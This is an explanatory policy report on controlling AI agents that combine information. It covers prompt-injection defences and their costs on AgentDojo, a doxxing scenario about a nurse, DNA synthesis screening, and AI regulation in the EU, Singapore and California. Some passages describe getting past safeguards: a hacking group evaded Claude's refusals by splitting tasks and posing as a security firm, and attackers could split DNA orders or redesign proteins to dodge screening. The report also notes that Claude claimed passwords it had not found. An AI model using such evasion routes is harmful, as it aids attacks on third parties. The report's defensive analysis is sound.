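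The software rewrites a query so that the database checks the rule while it computes the answer. For example, if each row of a result must draw on at least two people's receipts, the rewritten query counts the people behind each row and removes any row with only one. In tests on five database systems, this added almost no time on average.

However, the method checks only one query at a time. It would allow both of the averages that revealed the boat owner's income, because each drew on at least 19 people. Preventing that requires a limit across queries, such as a privacy budget. The database also can't control what a model does with the rows after receiving them.

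### What the checks cost

Most tests of these systems use AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in banking, travel, messaging and office work, with attacks hidden in tool outputs. *DRIFT* (2025) reports that, with GPT-4o-mini, CaMeL cut the rate of successful attacks from 30.7% to zero but also lowered the rate of completed tasks from 48.3% to 35.4%.

CaMeL is also slow. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) found that it took about 13 times as long as an undefended agent on a subset of tasks, and *AttriGuard* (2026) puts the slowdown at between 10 and 100 times. CaMeL also increases the amount of text the models process. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) estimates less than three times as much for the median task, while *DRIFT* estimates about seven times as much in total, but these two papers used different models.

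The design loses more performance when an agent has to work through a screen, where it can't easily plan ahead. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted the design for agents that click and type. The adapted version kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models.

Girrens and Wang measured the effect of the labels separately by running their own system, SPA, with and without them. SPA also writes its whole plan before it reads any outside content. The label checks reduced the share of tasks completed from 53.0% to 29.0%. Most of the rejected plans used outside information in an important action, which many legitimate tasks require. Paying an invoice, for instance, usually means using an account number that somebody else wrote.

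The labels had little measurable benefit. Four of 949 attacks succeeded without them, and none succeeded with them. But AgentDojo may now be too easy to show how much labels help. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), every model tested resisted all 105 attacks even with the policy checks turned off.

Kolluri and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, argue that such comparisons also overstate the control's drawbacks. Real products often ask a person to approve each important action, while the benchmarks let an undefended agent act without approval. They therefore counted how many approvals each kind of agent would need when running on the model o3-mini.

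| When the agent asks for approval | Approvals needed | Tasks completed with no approval |
|---|---|---|
| Before every important action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Only when a label check fails | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| As above, with untrusted text hidden from the planner | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| As above, with a planner that knows the rules | about 17 | 59.1% |

The counts are totals for all the tasks each agent completed, averaged over five runs. Fewer requests matter because people who receive too many start to approve them without reading them. The last agent can also ask the user to vouch for a document. If an email contains a list of ten jobs, the user can approve the email once instead of approving each job. This reduces requests for a company whose agents would otherwise ask about everything, but not for one whose agents already act unsupervised.

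The way agents are arranged can affect label creep. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of agents sharing tasks of up to 20 tool calls, without using a language model. Sensitive labels reached more tool calls when every message went through a central coordinator than when agents could contact each other directly. The difference was about five percentage points when four of 20 calls were sensitive.

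Giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents also helped. Adding more agents helped too, but the number of connections to monitor grew as fast as the square of the number of agents in the worst case. Gregory and colleagues conclude that no arrangement prevents the problem completely, partly because they assume that nobody can ever remove a label.

Someone has to be able to remove labels, because otherwise a summary of harmless facts stays as restricted as its source. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) says that a policy must authorise any such removal. Someone still has to write that policy and decide which summaries are harmless.

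### Three gates in the nurse's case

CaMeL, SPA, ToolFence and the agents that Kolluri and colleagues tested all treat the user as honest and outside content as possibly hostile. In the nurse's case, the user means harm. The same software could enforce rules against the user, but the company running the agent would have to write them. Asking the user for approval would not help, because the user wants the agent to succeed. Results on prompt injection therefore don't measure how well these systems would protect the nurse.

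Suppose the company labels everything the agent reads from a pseudonymous account and checks those labels at three gates. The original agent matched the clues to a name itself, but suppose a people-search service is also available that takes a description and returns named candidates.

| Gate | Information available | What it could block | What it would wrongly block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search tool | Each query and the pages already read | Opening lists of named people after reading one account's history | A reader who likes a rower's posts and looks for a local coach |
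| Identity lookup | The clues, their labels and the candidates' names | Matching the account to a person who has not consented | A user checking whether the account is impersonating a friend |
| Message sending | The recipient, the text and the source of the address | Writing to someone the agent identified from the account | A moderator warning a user that someone has posted their home address |

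Only the search gate could keep the nurse's name from the original agent, but it would have to block ordinary pages such as a rowing club's list of coaches. A single query about coaches looks harmless, so the gate has to rely on the session's history. That history can be hard to tell apart from ordinary use, because many people read forum posts and then search for something related. The gate also doesn't help if the model learned the name during training.

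The identity lookup is the best-informed place to make the decision, because the clues and names are together there. A rule there would not affect ordinary web searches, but the original agent would never reach it. The rule also depends on the labels. An outside service that receives the clues without a label can't distinguish a search for the nurse from a search for an old classmate.

At the message gate, where the address came from matters more than what the text says, since the text may be polite. ToolFence shows how software can check where such details come from. If a user asks an agent to pay the company named in a particular bill, the software allows a payment to that company but blocks the same amount to any other account. With one model on AgentDojo, ToolFence reduced successful attacks from 21.2% to zero. When there was no attack, completed tasks fell by two percentage points. In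 the nurse's case, a similar rule would hold a message if the agent had found the address by following up a pseudonymous account.

By then, the agent has the name and could give it to the user, who could write the message without the agent. So the company would also have to check the agent's answer. SPA does this by blacking out any part of an answer whose label forbids showing it. A description such as "a children's nurse who coaches rowing" would carry the same label as the name, so the software could hide that too. Agents in the AgentDoxx tests often gave such descriptions instead of a name.

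### Where the gates stop working

A gate has information only about the sessions that pass through it. Within one system, labels can carry over from one request to the next, and SPA keeps them with the results it stores. The shared record that Kaptein and colleagues propose covers all the agents in one organisation, but they leave open how several organisations could share one. Such a record would itself be a privacy risk, because it could show who had looked into whom.

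A gate on tool calls also cannot stop a model from combining facts already in its context. Once the agent has read both the nurse's posts and the hospital's staff list, the model can match them without calling a tool. The software has to act earlier, by keeping the second source out, or later, by restricting everything the agent produces, and either choice also blocks harmless work.

The gates also require someone other than the user to control the agent's software. Kaptein and colleagues note that their rules are enforceable only if the agent stays inside the environment the organisation controls. A person who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can leave the gates out. Only the companies running outside services could then refuse a request, and they would have to decide without labels or the agent's history. For example, the search company would receive only a query about rowing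 coaches, and the email company only a message addressed to a nurse.

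## Does the approach extend to biological and cyber risks?

A search company that receives one query about rowing coaches is badly placed to stop an agent, but a company that sells something rarer and can tell from each order what the buyer wants is much better placed. The privacy cases suggest four conditions under which controlling a component works.

| Condition | Where it holds | Where it fails |
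|---|---|---|
| The component is scarce, so users can't easily get it or a substitute elsewhere | Clearview's database of faceprints | Web search, which several companies offer |
| The operator can see what each use is for | An identity lookup that receives the clues and returns a name | A search for local rowing coaches |
| Few organisations operate it | The gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act | Websites that list staff or club members |
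| Most lawful users can do without it or prove who they are | Researchers applying for linked health records | People looking for an old classmate |

A control needs all four to some degree. If a free substitute exists, for example, careful checks on a seller's customers achieve little.

### Why DNA orders are a good place for a control

The genetic sequences of many viruses are online, and AI models can help people interpret them or design new ones. But a sequence can't infect anyone until somebody makes the physical material. Most laboratories order synthetic DNA from companies that make whatever sequence the customer sends. Christine Wormuth, who heads the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security non-profit, describes obtaining the DNA as the point where "digital ideas become physical reality". The order is therefore a combination point, even though no AI company handles it.

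The most detailed case for control at this point is *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), from the Institute for Progress, a think tank. Its authors are at Sentinel Bio, which funds work on screening. With research partners, they assessed more than 200 other places to intervene, from pipettes to biosafety cabinets, and found none as promising. For instance, a rule on bacterial growth medium would fail because hobbyists make their own, but they can't easily replicate commercial synthesis of gene-length DNA, which needs sophisticated chemistry and quality control.

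The supplier also learns from an order who is buying and what they want. Screening software compares the sequence with a database of sequences linked to dangerous pathogens and toxins. The supplier vets the customer, for example by looking at their employer and publications and by checking sanctions lists. Vaccine researchers also order sequences that match the database, so a match doesn't prove bad intent, and staff may ask for more information before they ship, refuse or report the order. A supplier therefore has much more information than a model asked to write an email about a project deadline.

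About 200 companies worldwide sell gene-length DNA, and about 70% of them are in the United States, China and the European Union. Up to five times as many companies make shorter strands, which customers can join together, so the third condition holds less well for shorter strands.

Biologists need synthetic DNA, but most of them work for an institution that a supplier can check. IFP cites a study in which checking a customer cost $14.04 with a human reviewer and $1.18 with AI assistance, and the AI-assisted checks were at least as accurate. By comparison, a typical gene-length order costs between $70 and $210. For the most worrying products, the EESC (2026), a committee that advises EU lawmakers, would go further and license recipients, as governments do for chemicals used to make illegal drugs.

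### What screening catches and misses

IFP knows of no case in which anyone used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon, so nobody can count the attacks that screening has prevented. The evidence comes from tests of screening, including a public study in 2025 which suggested that many suppliers shipped potentially dangerous sequences without adequate checks. Other researchers disputed its methods, but IFP says that several unpublished studies support the general conclusion. The researchers behind those studies kept them private to avoid exposing specific weaknesses, which is sensible but leaves outsiders unable to judge the results.

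A team led by Microsoft scientists reported in *Science* in 2025 that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that screening software missed many of them. After its makers updated it, the software flagged an average of 97% of the redesigned sequences that the team judged most likely to work. According to IFP, later laboratory tests on a few harmless proteins found that similar redesigns didn't reliably keep their function. A sequence that escapes the software may therefore be useless to an attacker.

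For now the larger weakness is that an attacker can go to a supplier that doesn't screen. Suppose 80% of suppliers screen, and each of those catches 90% of dangerous orders. An attacker who picks a supplier at random succeeds with probability

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28

Much of the protection depends on what happens after a refusal. If each attempt has a 28% chance of success and a refusal has no further consequences, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is 1 − 0.72⁵, or about 81%. If half of all refusals lead to a report that stops the attacker, then in each round 28% of the remaining attackers succeed, 36% are stopped and 36% try again, so 28/64, or about 44%, eventually succeed. If every refusal stopped the attacker, only 28% would succeed.

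IFP's own model adds the possibility that attackers give up before ordering. In this model, raising the share of suppliers that screen from 10% to 20% achieves almost nothing, but protection improves rapidly above 50 or 60%. These results depend on assumptions about how attackers behave, and there is little evidence for those assumptions. IFP also assumes that attackers can't easily tell which suppliers screen, so it warns against publishing lists of those that do. Rules that direct buyers to certified suppliers conflict with this advice, because buyers have to know which suppliers are certified.

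Checking each order separately has the same weakness that statistical agencies found in approving each question separately. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, warns that an attacker could split a dangerous sequence across orders to several suppliers, according to 王 (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese news report on new American rules for synthetic DNA. The Scientist's opinion article *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* adds that AI could help someone divide a design into parts that look harmless when suppliers review them separately.

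No supplier can detect an order divided among several companies from its own records alone. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined DNA company executives in an open letter, FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). It asks Congress to require suppliers to record orders and sequences, so that investigators can trace a threat even if no single sequence looked suspicious. Each supplier's records can help investigators after an attack, and the prospect of being traced may deter some attackers. But to stop a divided order before it ships, someone must compare pending orders across companies. IFP reports early efforts to build a clearinghouse for this and says coordination is as much of a problem as technology. Drug companies may object because their orders can reveal unpublished research.

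### The rules in late 2026

Until recently, screening was mostly voluntary. *Protecting DNA Data Storage* (Diggans, 2025) reports that the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agree to screen, had 40 members in 10 countries in 2025.

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that will require everyone who receives federal money for life-science research to buy synthetic DNA and synthesis machines only from certified suppliers, as NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains. A certified supplier must check its customers, use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will now test suppliers, which vouched for their own screening under the previous framework, from 2024. A researcher who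 breaks the rules can lose funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals may still buy from anyone, so suppliers that serve only such customers have little reason to pay for screening. The policy covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory, and requires new ones to refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised. But Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, cited by 王, points out that it doesn't cover the many machines already in use, and that people can also alter DNA without synthesising it from scratch. IFP considers controls on live pathogens comparably important, because someone who has a pathogen doesn't need to order its genome.

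A bill from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would require every gene synthesis supplier that sells to American customers to screen orders, and would add audits and adversarial tests, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*. Congress has not passed it.

Britain relies on screening guidance it published in 2024. In August 2026, ministers were considering whether to make screening a legal duty, perhaps by amending existing laws (The Star, *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons*, 2026). The EU's proposed Biotech Act would place controls on a list of sensitive sequences and make them traceable. It was still going through the legislative process in April 2026 (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026).

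National rules can affect suppliers in other countries. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that American conditions on market access may spread screening without a treaty. IFP gives the small example of a German supplier that adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American research grants.

### Screening and model safeguards together

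Screening an order works the same way whichever model, software or private data produced the design. The systems and asset gains that Goemans and colleagues describe can make a test of the model out of date, but a buyer still has to place the order.

Some evidence suggests that knowledge was not the only barrier as of mid-2025. IFP describes a trial, partly funded by Sentinel Bio, in which 153 people new to biology spent eight weeks on laboratory experiments. Access to language models did not substantially help them complete the full set of tasks needed to make a virus, though the group with access did better on 16 of 17 individual tasks. The models in that trial are now more than a year old, and IFP expects later trials to find a larger effect. If that is right, the order will matter more as a safeguard, because more people will be able to use what they receive.

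Safeguards in the model can also help the supplier. According to NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility*, Google DeepMind has developed SynthID Bio, an early method for putting a hidden mark in AI-designed proteins without spoiling their function. A DNA supplier that finds the mark knows the sequence came from an AI tool and could examine it more closely. A sequence without the mark may still have come from an AI tool, because an attacker can use one that doesn't add it.

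### Attacks made of ordinary software

A hacker doesn't need to order anything like DNA. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to try to spy on about 30 companies and government agencies, and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, while people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

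Most of the tools were open-source programs that security testers use every day. The group added software that connected these tools to the model and passed results from one step to the next. Goemans and colleagues cite it as an example of a systems gain.

The tools meet none of the four conditions. Anyone can download a network scanner, and its developers don't learn what a user does with it. Copies are widespread, and the people who defend networks need the same programs. Requiring a licence to download one would mainly inconvenience defenders, because an attacker could get a copy elsewhere. An attacker can also reach the target over the internet from another country.

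The model was the only component in the attack whose operator could see much of what was happening. The group got around its refusals by dividing the work into small technical tasks and pretending to be a security firm carrying out a defensive test. Anthropic then noticed the pattern of activity, banned the accounts as it found them and warned the organisations affected. That took about ten days, and the group had already got into some systems. Anthropic published few technical details that outsiders could use to check its claims. It also reported that Claude sometimes claimed to have found passwords that didn't work, which helped the targets.

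Anthropic's monitoring was in practice a control at a combination point. The individual tasks looked like legitimate security work, but they all passed through one company's computers, where somebody could examine them together. A DNA clearinghouse would have the same advantage. The advantage disappears if the attacker spreads the tasks over several AI companies or runs an open-weight model.

The owner of the target controls the last step of a cyberattack. A bank can require a second proof of identity at login or repair a flaw in its software, and the repair works no matter who attacks or which model they use. There are far too many owners for the third condition to hold, and some are slow to act. But each has a reason to protect its own systems, whereas a DNA supplier's precautions mostly protect other people. Defending people against a new virus also takes much longer than updating a computer.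 According to IFP, low-income countries waited more than two years for adequate vaccine coverage during the COVID-19 pandemic.

### Access for vetted organisations

AI companies have started to restrict their models' strongest biological and cyber capabilities to customers they have vetted. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announces that Britain's new lab will get "trusted access" to OpenAI's most capable relevant models. Anthropic has also promised trusted access, and Google DeepMind will look to provide it. The lab will use the models to detect outbreaks earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments.

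Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it was releasing one underlying model as two products. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards against dangerous work in biology and cybersecurity. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Claude Mythos 5.2.

These programmes are a form of model-level governance, because the developer restricts access based on what the model can do. But both Claude products use the same model, and a customer check, much like a DNA supplier's, determines who can use which. This check doesn't control combination, because a vetted company can connect the model to any tools and data it likes unless the developer also monitors or limits the tool calls.

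Judged by the four conditions, the strongest models are easier to control than hacking tools. Few companies operate them, and those companies can see the requests. The models are scarce only while open-weight models lag behind. Verifying customers works well for a hospital or a bank, but an independent security researcher with no employer may struggle to qualify. Verification also does little against a criminal who steals a vetted customer's login.

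IFP proposes a single credential that a biologist could use with both DNA suppliers and AI companies. This would save the biologist from repeated checks. It might also reveal suspicious behaviour that no company could see alone, such as a customer placing an unusual DNA order after an AI model refused to help them.

### Can a court restrict knowledge assembled from public sources?

Controls on DNA orders do not restrict the design itself. In 1979 the US government tried to suppress a dangerous synthesis of information directly, when *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to print an article by Howard Morland explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and said he had pieced the explanation together from encyclopaedias, other published material, interviews and tours of weapons plants.

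In *United States v. Progressive*, the government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts information about nuclear weapon design, whatever its source. It argued that it could censor even public facts if they became dangerous "when drawn together, synthesized and collated". Robert Warren, a federal judge in Wisconsin, temporarily blocked publication in March 1979. He accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb at home, but thought the article might help a medium-sized country build one sooner. He also found that some of the article's main concepts were not public, so his decision did not rest only on the danger of combining public facts.

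The order lasted about six months. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, set out similar ideas in a letter to a senator, and a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed it on 16 September. The government dropped the case the next day, before an appeals court had ruled, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article that November.

The case shows that a judge may block a synthesis of partly public facts, but it is a weak precedent. One trial judge made a preliminary decision under a statute written for nuclear weapons because he feared nuclear war. Congress has passed no equivalent law for pathogens or software flaws. The harm from naming a nurse is also far smaller than the harm from nuclear war.

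The restriction also failed in practice because it applied only to the magazine, and everyone else could still use the same sources. Hansen needed expertise and years of collecting material to write his letter. A capable agent could let many more people do the same kind of synthesis in private, with no publisher for the government to sue.

Readers of Morland's article could not have built a bomb from it alone, because they would also have needed nuclear material and a large industrial plant. DNA suppliers could provide a similar but lower barrier in biology, since DNA is far easier to make than weapons-grade uranium. But an attacker with working instructions for breaking into a computer system may need only an internet connection to carry them out.

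## Who would run these controls, and what would they cost?

A DNA supplier receives a whole order and can refuse it. No single company receives the whole search for the nurse, but several handle part of it. One or more of them would have to run any control on combining the parts.

| Possible operator | What it can see | What it can refuse | Incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent platform, which runs the agent for its users | The request, the tool calls and the answer | Any step, or the whole account | Risks scandals and lawsuits, but loses users if it refuses too much |
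| Search service | Separate queries, often with only an account number | A query or a result | Earns money from queries and rarely gets the blame |
| Data broker or lookup service | The clues, the matching record and the paying customer | A lookup or a customer | Earns money from lookups, while the harm falls on someone else |
| Operator of an action API | The recipient, the content and the number of actions | A message, payment or order | Loses money from spam and fraud |
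| Organisation that deploys agents | Its own data, staff and agents | Access to its data and tools | Owes duties to its customers and staff |

Companies that run action APIs already refuse many requests when misuse hurts them. Since February 2024, Google has required anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses to prove where the mail comes from and to keep spam complaints below 0.3%. Spam annoys Google's users, so Google has good reason to enforce these rules. A single polite email to a nurse would be far below the 5,000-message threshold.

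Lookup services have better information but a weaker incentive. In 2005 the American data broker ChoicePoint disclosed that criminals posing as legitimate businesses had bought people's records. More than 163,000 people were affected. US law already required ChoicePoint to check who was buying some of these records and why. The Federal Trade Commission said the company had ignored obvious warning signs, and ChoicePoint agreed in 2006 to pay $15 million in penalties and compensation.

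An organisation that deploys agents has the most control over those it runs itself. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes how that control weakens as agents deal with outsiders. A company whose own agents process claims can change or stop any of them. If it sends an agent into a marketplace with other firms' agents, it depends on rules the firms have agreed on. On the open internet, no one has authority over all the agents. The nurse's case is harder still, because the agent's user is a private person whom no organisation supervises.

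### What providers offer today

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 ways to govern AI models while they are running, such as logging requests, proving which model produced an answer and limiting what an agent may do. Ansari studied the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon, and counted 15 of the 20 controls as available, meaning that a major provider already had the underlying technology in commercial use.

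Many of them work only if the customer, usually a business building its own product, does its part.

| Control | What providers supply | What depends on the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval records | All four can show which sources an agent used | Keeping and checking the records |
| Answer filters | Anthropic enforces its policy on its own servers, while OpenAI offers a free checking service | With OpenAI's service, sending the text to be checked |
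| Limits on tool calls | All four let customers define permitted tools and inputs | Deciding what to permit |
| Sandboxes, which isolate an agent's actions from other systems | OpenAI supplies one ready-made | With the other three, mostly building one |
| Account suspension | Anthropic can slow, suspend or end a customer's access | Nothing |

Ansari also rated the controls against adversaries with different roles and resources. Thirteen of the 20 were rated adequate against a user with few resources, six against a moderately capable user and three against a state-level user. Fewer were rated adequate against an organisation that deploys a model and wants to evade the controls. Nine were adequate if that organisation had few resources, two if it was moderately capable and none if it was a state running models on its own computers.

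These are one researcher's judgements. A second person re-rated the availability of seven controls and agreed exactly on five.

The person looking for the nurse has few resources, and Ansari rates 13 controls as adequate against such users. But those ratings mostly concern threats such as prohibited content and attempts to get round safeguards, and a search for the nurse can consist entirely of permitted steps. The control that would help most is tracking information as it moves between tools, which the taxonomy includes only as a variant of limits on tool calls.

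The analysis supports putting some controls outside the model. Someone who retrains a model can remove its refusals, but a separate filter, a rate limit or an account suspension still works unless that person also controls the platform.

### The EU's rules for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act sets rules for whole AI systems, which can include an agent and its tools, as well as duties for model developers. A system counts as high-risk if its intended use falls within one of eight areas, such as hiring, education or law enforcement, or if it is part of certain regulated products. The provider of a high-risk system must manage risks throughout the system's life, design it so that people can oversee it, and build in automatic logging. An organisation that uses the system must follow the provider's instructions, assign people to oversee it and keep the logs for at least six months.

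These duties do not apply yet. In June 2026, lawmakers postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the eight areas and to 2 August 2028 for products.

An agent that can search, write and send email has no single intended use. Gardhouse and colleagues report that draft guidelines from May 2026 would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider clearly excluded high-risk uses in all its instructions, contracts and terms. A disclaimer would not be enough if those materials showed that such uses were feasible and foreseeable.

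Even so, the rules would probably miss the nurse's case. Identifying the author of forum posts does not fall under any of the eight areas, though some police uses may. The person who runs the search also has no duties as a user of the system, because the Act does not cover personal, non-professional use.

### Rules aimed at artefacts, and the problem of many hands

Gardhouse and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the Act's artefact-centric approach, not just to a gap in the list of uses. Under this approach, duties depend on a system's intended purpose or a model's estimated capabilities. Suppose a company sells an agent for scheduling meetings, and a customer later connects it to a people-search service. The agent can now do something much more dangerous, but its stated purpose and underlying model haven't changed, so no stricter duties apply.

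The Act partly addresses this criticism. If a company makes a system high-risk by changing its purpose, that company takes on the provider's duties, and the original provider must generally help it comply. The code of practice for the most capable models also calls for developers to test those models with tools. The criticism therefore applies mainly to agents that gain new tools without a change in their official purpose.

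Laws in California and New York instead place duties on large developers. This avoids classifying each system, but Gardhouse and colleagues point out that it can miss a capable agent from a small company.

They call their other main concern the "many-hands problem". Several organisations shape what an agent does, so none of them fully knows the risk or is fully responsible for it. In the nurse's case, the developer may know from tests how well the model identifies people, but the platform knows which tools the agent has. The Act relies on developers to pass information to the companies that build on their models, but a developer cannot foresee every set of tools.

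Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that the EU's AI Office or another central body start by pooling the information companies already report. They also want downstream companies to have the technical means to monitor and override agents. The AI Office had about 125 staff in late 2025 across all its work. METR, a private organisation that tests AI models, had 30 people working almost entirely on the risks of agents. A central office of that size could look for patterns in reports, but it could hardly review individual searches.

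Authorities have one power over connections between companies. After finding that a system breaks the Act, they can in some circumstances ask other companies to restrict the APIs through which people reach it. This would help against a service built to unmask people, if the Act covered that service, but only after the violation had happened.

### Singapore's framework for deployers

Singapore released its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in Davos on 22 January 2026. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) describes it as apparently the only formal framework written specifically for agentic AI at the time.

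The guidance is voluntary and addresses organisations that deploy agents. It advises them to assess the risks first, limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data, make named people accountable, and require human approval at important points. It also recommends technical controls, such as restricting an agent to approved services, and training for the people who use the agent. The guidance deals with tools and permissions more directly than the AI Act does, but carries no penalties of its own. It suits a hospital that wants to keep its agent from joining patient files to staff records.

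Government technologists in Singapore have separately proposed a useful way to write such limits. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) attaches controls to what an agent can do, such as search the internet or make payments, instead of to particular tools. Many companies sell similar search tools, so a rule about one of them would soon be out of date. However, the scheme traces each risk to a single element of the system, such as one capability or one part of its design, so it has no obvious place for a danger that appears only when an agent has two capabilities together.

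### California's Delete Act

California has gone furthest with data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal information about people who are not their customers. Its Delete Act lets residents send a single deletion request to all registered brokers through a state website called DROP (Delete Request and Opt-out Platform), which opened in January 2026.

CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026) explains the process. A resident enters details such as an email address, and the website converts each one into a hash, a string of characters that is always the same for the same input. Since 1 August more than 600 active brokers have had to download these hashes and compare them with their own records. A broker that finds a match must delete the person's data, unless an exemption applies. Because a match requires both sides to have the same details, residents are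 more likely to be matched if they enter more of them.

According to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Deletion obligations under DROP are here*, a broker that has deleted a person's data must delete it again if the broker reacquires it, and may not sell new data about that person. A broker that refuses a request must tell the state which exemption it relied on.

Smalley (2026), in *California privacy agency director Kemp to leave after two-year tenure*, reports that more than 600,000 Californians had used DROP by late November, with an average of over 200 deletions each. That is heavy use for a system whose penalties began in August, though the users are only about 1.5% of the state's population.

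The total is less informative than it looks. Tobin (2026), in *The Fine Print*, a series on a privacy company's blog, notes that the announcement does not explain how the agency counts a deletion. The figures come from brokers' own reports, and outside audits start only in 2028. A broker may also mark a request as "deleted" after removing only the data it has no legal ground to keep. Tobin counts eight permitted purposes in one section of the law alone.

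A broker that ignores deletion requests faces a fine of $200 per person per day, according to Manatt's *California’s First-of-Its-Kind Data Deletion Platform Goes Live*. For a broker holding records on all 600,000 of the platform's users, that would be $120 million a day. Actual penalties have been much smaller. Law360's *Calif. Privacy Agency Keeps Regulatory Heat On Data Brokers* reports a $36,400 fine on a Virginia company for registering late, equal to 182 days at $200 a day.

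Brokers must also disclose whether they sold data to, or shared it with, developers of generative AI in the past year. Because this disclosure concerns AI developers, it need not reveal that an ordinary customer's agent has been buying lookups. CalPrivacy's *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026) says that some brokers have filed incorrect registrations, which also carry a penalty of $200 a day.

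The act shows that a government can make hundreds of companies delete records an agent might otherwise search, without judging any search. It would give the nurse some protection, since brokers often sell home addresses and phone numbers. It would not remove the hospital's staff page or the rowing club's list, because neither organisation is a data broker. Brokers may also keep information the government makes public, as JD Supra's *California’s Deletion Request and Opt-Out Platform (DROP) is Live* notes. In the Swiss location experiment, a public register of residents was one of the agent's most useful sources.

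### What lawful users would lose

A platform needs a history of its users' activity to recognise dangerous combinations, but that history would also reveal users' illnesses, politics and quarrels. Ansari says that monitoring individual queries is legally closer to surveillance of communications than to financial reporting, and that it is unclear how much monitoring privacy law permits. DROP has the same problem on a small scale, because a broker must keep a list of people who asked it to delete their data so that it can recognise that data if it arrives again.

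Controls would also give more power to a few companies. A platform that decides which searches are suspicious can favour its own services or shut out a competitor's agent, and cite safety in either case. In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity to stop its agent from shopping on Amazon's site on behalf of users. Amazon said the agent hid what it was and put customers at risk, while Perplexity accused Amazon of protecting its advertising business. Both accounts could be partly true, and a regulator would find it hard to separate the safety motive from the commercial one.

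Journalists, fraud investigators and researchers identify people by joining records. In 2018 the investigative group Bellingcat and its partner *The Insider* named a suspect in the Salisbury nerve agent attack as a Russian military intelligence officer. They matched his false identity to leaked databases and old photographs. A platform with a rule against identifying people would have had trouble distinguishing their work from stalking. Britain's National Fraud Initiative compares records across public bodies to find, for example, pensions still going to people who have died. A platform has little reason to protect such work, because it is blamed for helping a stalker but seldom for blocking a legitimate investigation.

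### Exemptions and short retention

Lawmakers can exempt good purposes from a restriction. In 1989 a stalker killed the actress Rebecca Schaeffer after a private investigator obtained her address from California's vehicle records. Congress later banned the release of such records except for 14 uses, including research and insurers' fraud investigations.

The list does not mention journalism. The *Chicago Sun-Times* used details from driving records to suggest that police officers in an identity parade looked too much like the suspect, and in 2015 a federal appeals court let the officers' lawsuit against the newspaper proceed. Adding journalists to such a list would help, but someone would have to decide who is a journalist. Stated purposes also need checking, as ChoicePoint's sales to criminals showed. A purpose test works best for institutions such as insurers and universities, which can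 prove what they do, and worst for a freelance reporter who cannot reveal a story in advance.

The usual response to concerns about logs is to delete them quickly. OpenAI keeps its abuse-detection logs for 30 days by default and lets approved customers opt out, according to Ansari. Google keeps its own for 90 days, or 60 for certain advanced models. Thirty days would have covered the ten or so days Anthropic spent investigating the 2025 hacking campaign, but might not be enough to help a nurse who learns months later that someone used an agent to locate them.

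A company also cannot guarantee that it will delete data on time. In May 2025 a US court hearing a copyright case brought by *The New York Times* ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had deleted. The order stayed in force until late September. A platform can reduce this risk by keeping only a record that an agent linked a pseudonymous account to a named person, instead of the whole conversation. But that record is still sensitive, and it gives an investigator less evidence.

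### Punishing re-identification instead

Governments could leave search and linkage alone and punish people who misuse them. Section 171 of the UK's Data Protection Act 2018 makes it a crime to knowingly or recklessly re-identify de-identified personal data without the consent of the organisation that de-identified it. Handling the re-identified data can also be an offence. The penalty is a fine.

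The act protects several lawful uses that a platform's rule might block. A defendant can argue that the re-identification was necessary to prevent crime or was justified in the public interest. Journalists and academics have a defence if they reasonably believed that publication would be in the public interest. Security researchers may test whether data is anonymous if they mean no harm and report what they find, within 72 hours where feasible.

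No conviction under section 171 seems to have been reported since it came into force in 2018. Section 170, on obtaining personal data without permission, has produced several. In 2022 a court ordered a former health adviser to pay £3,000 in compensation for looking at patients' records without a work reason. Hospitals log who opens a file, whereas someone who re-identifies a dataset on a home computer usually leaves no trace. The lack of convictions under section 171 therefore seems more likely to result from offences going undetected than from people being deterred.

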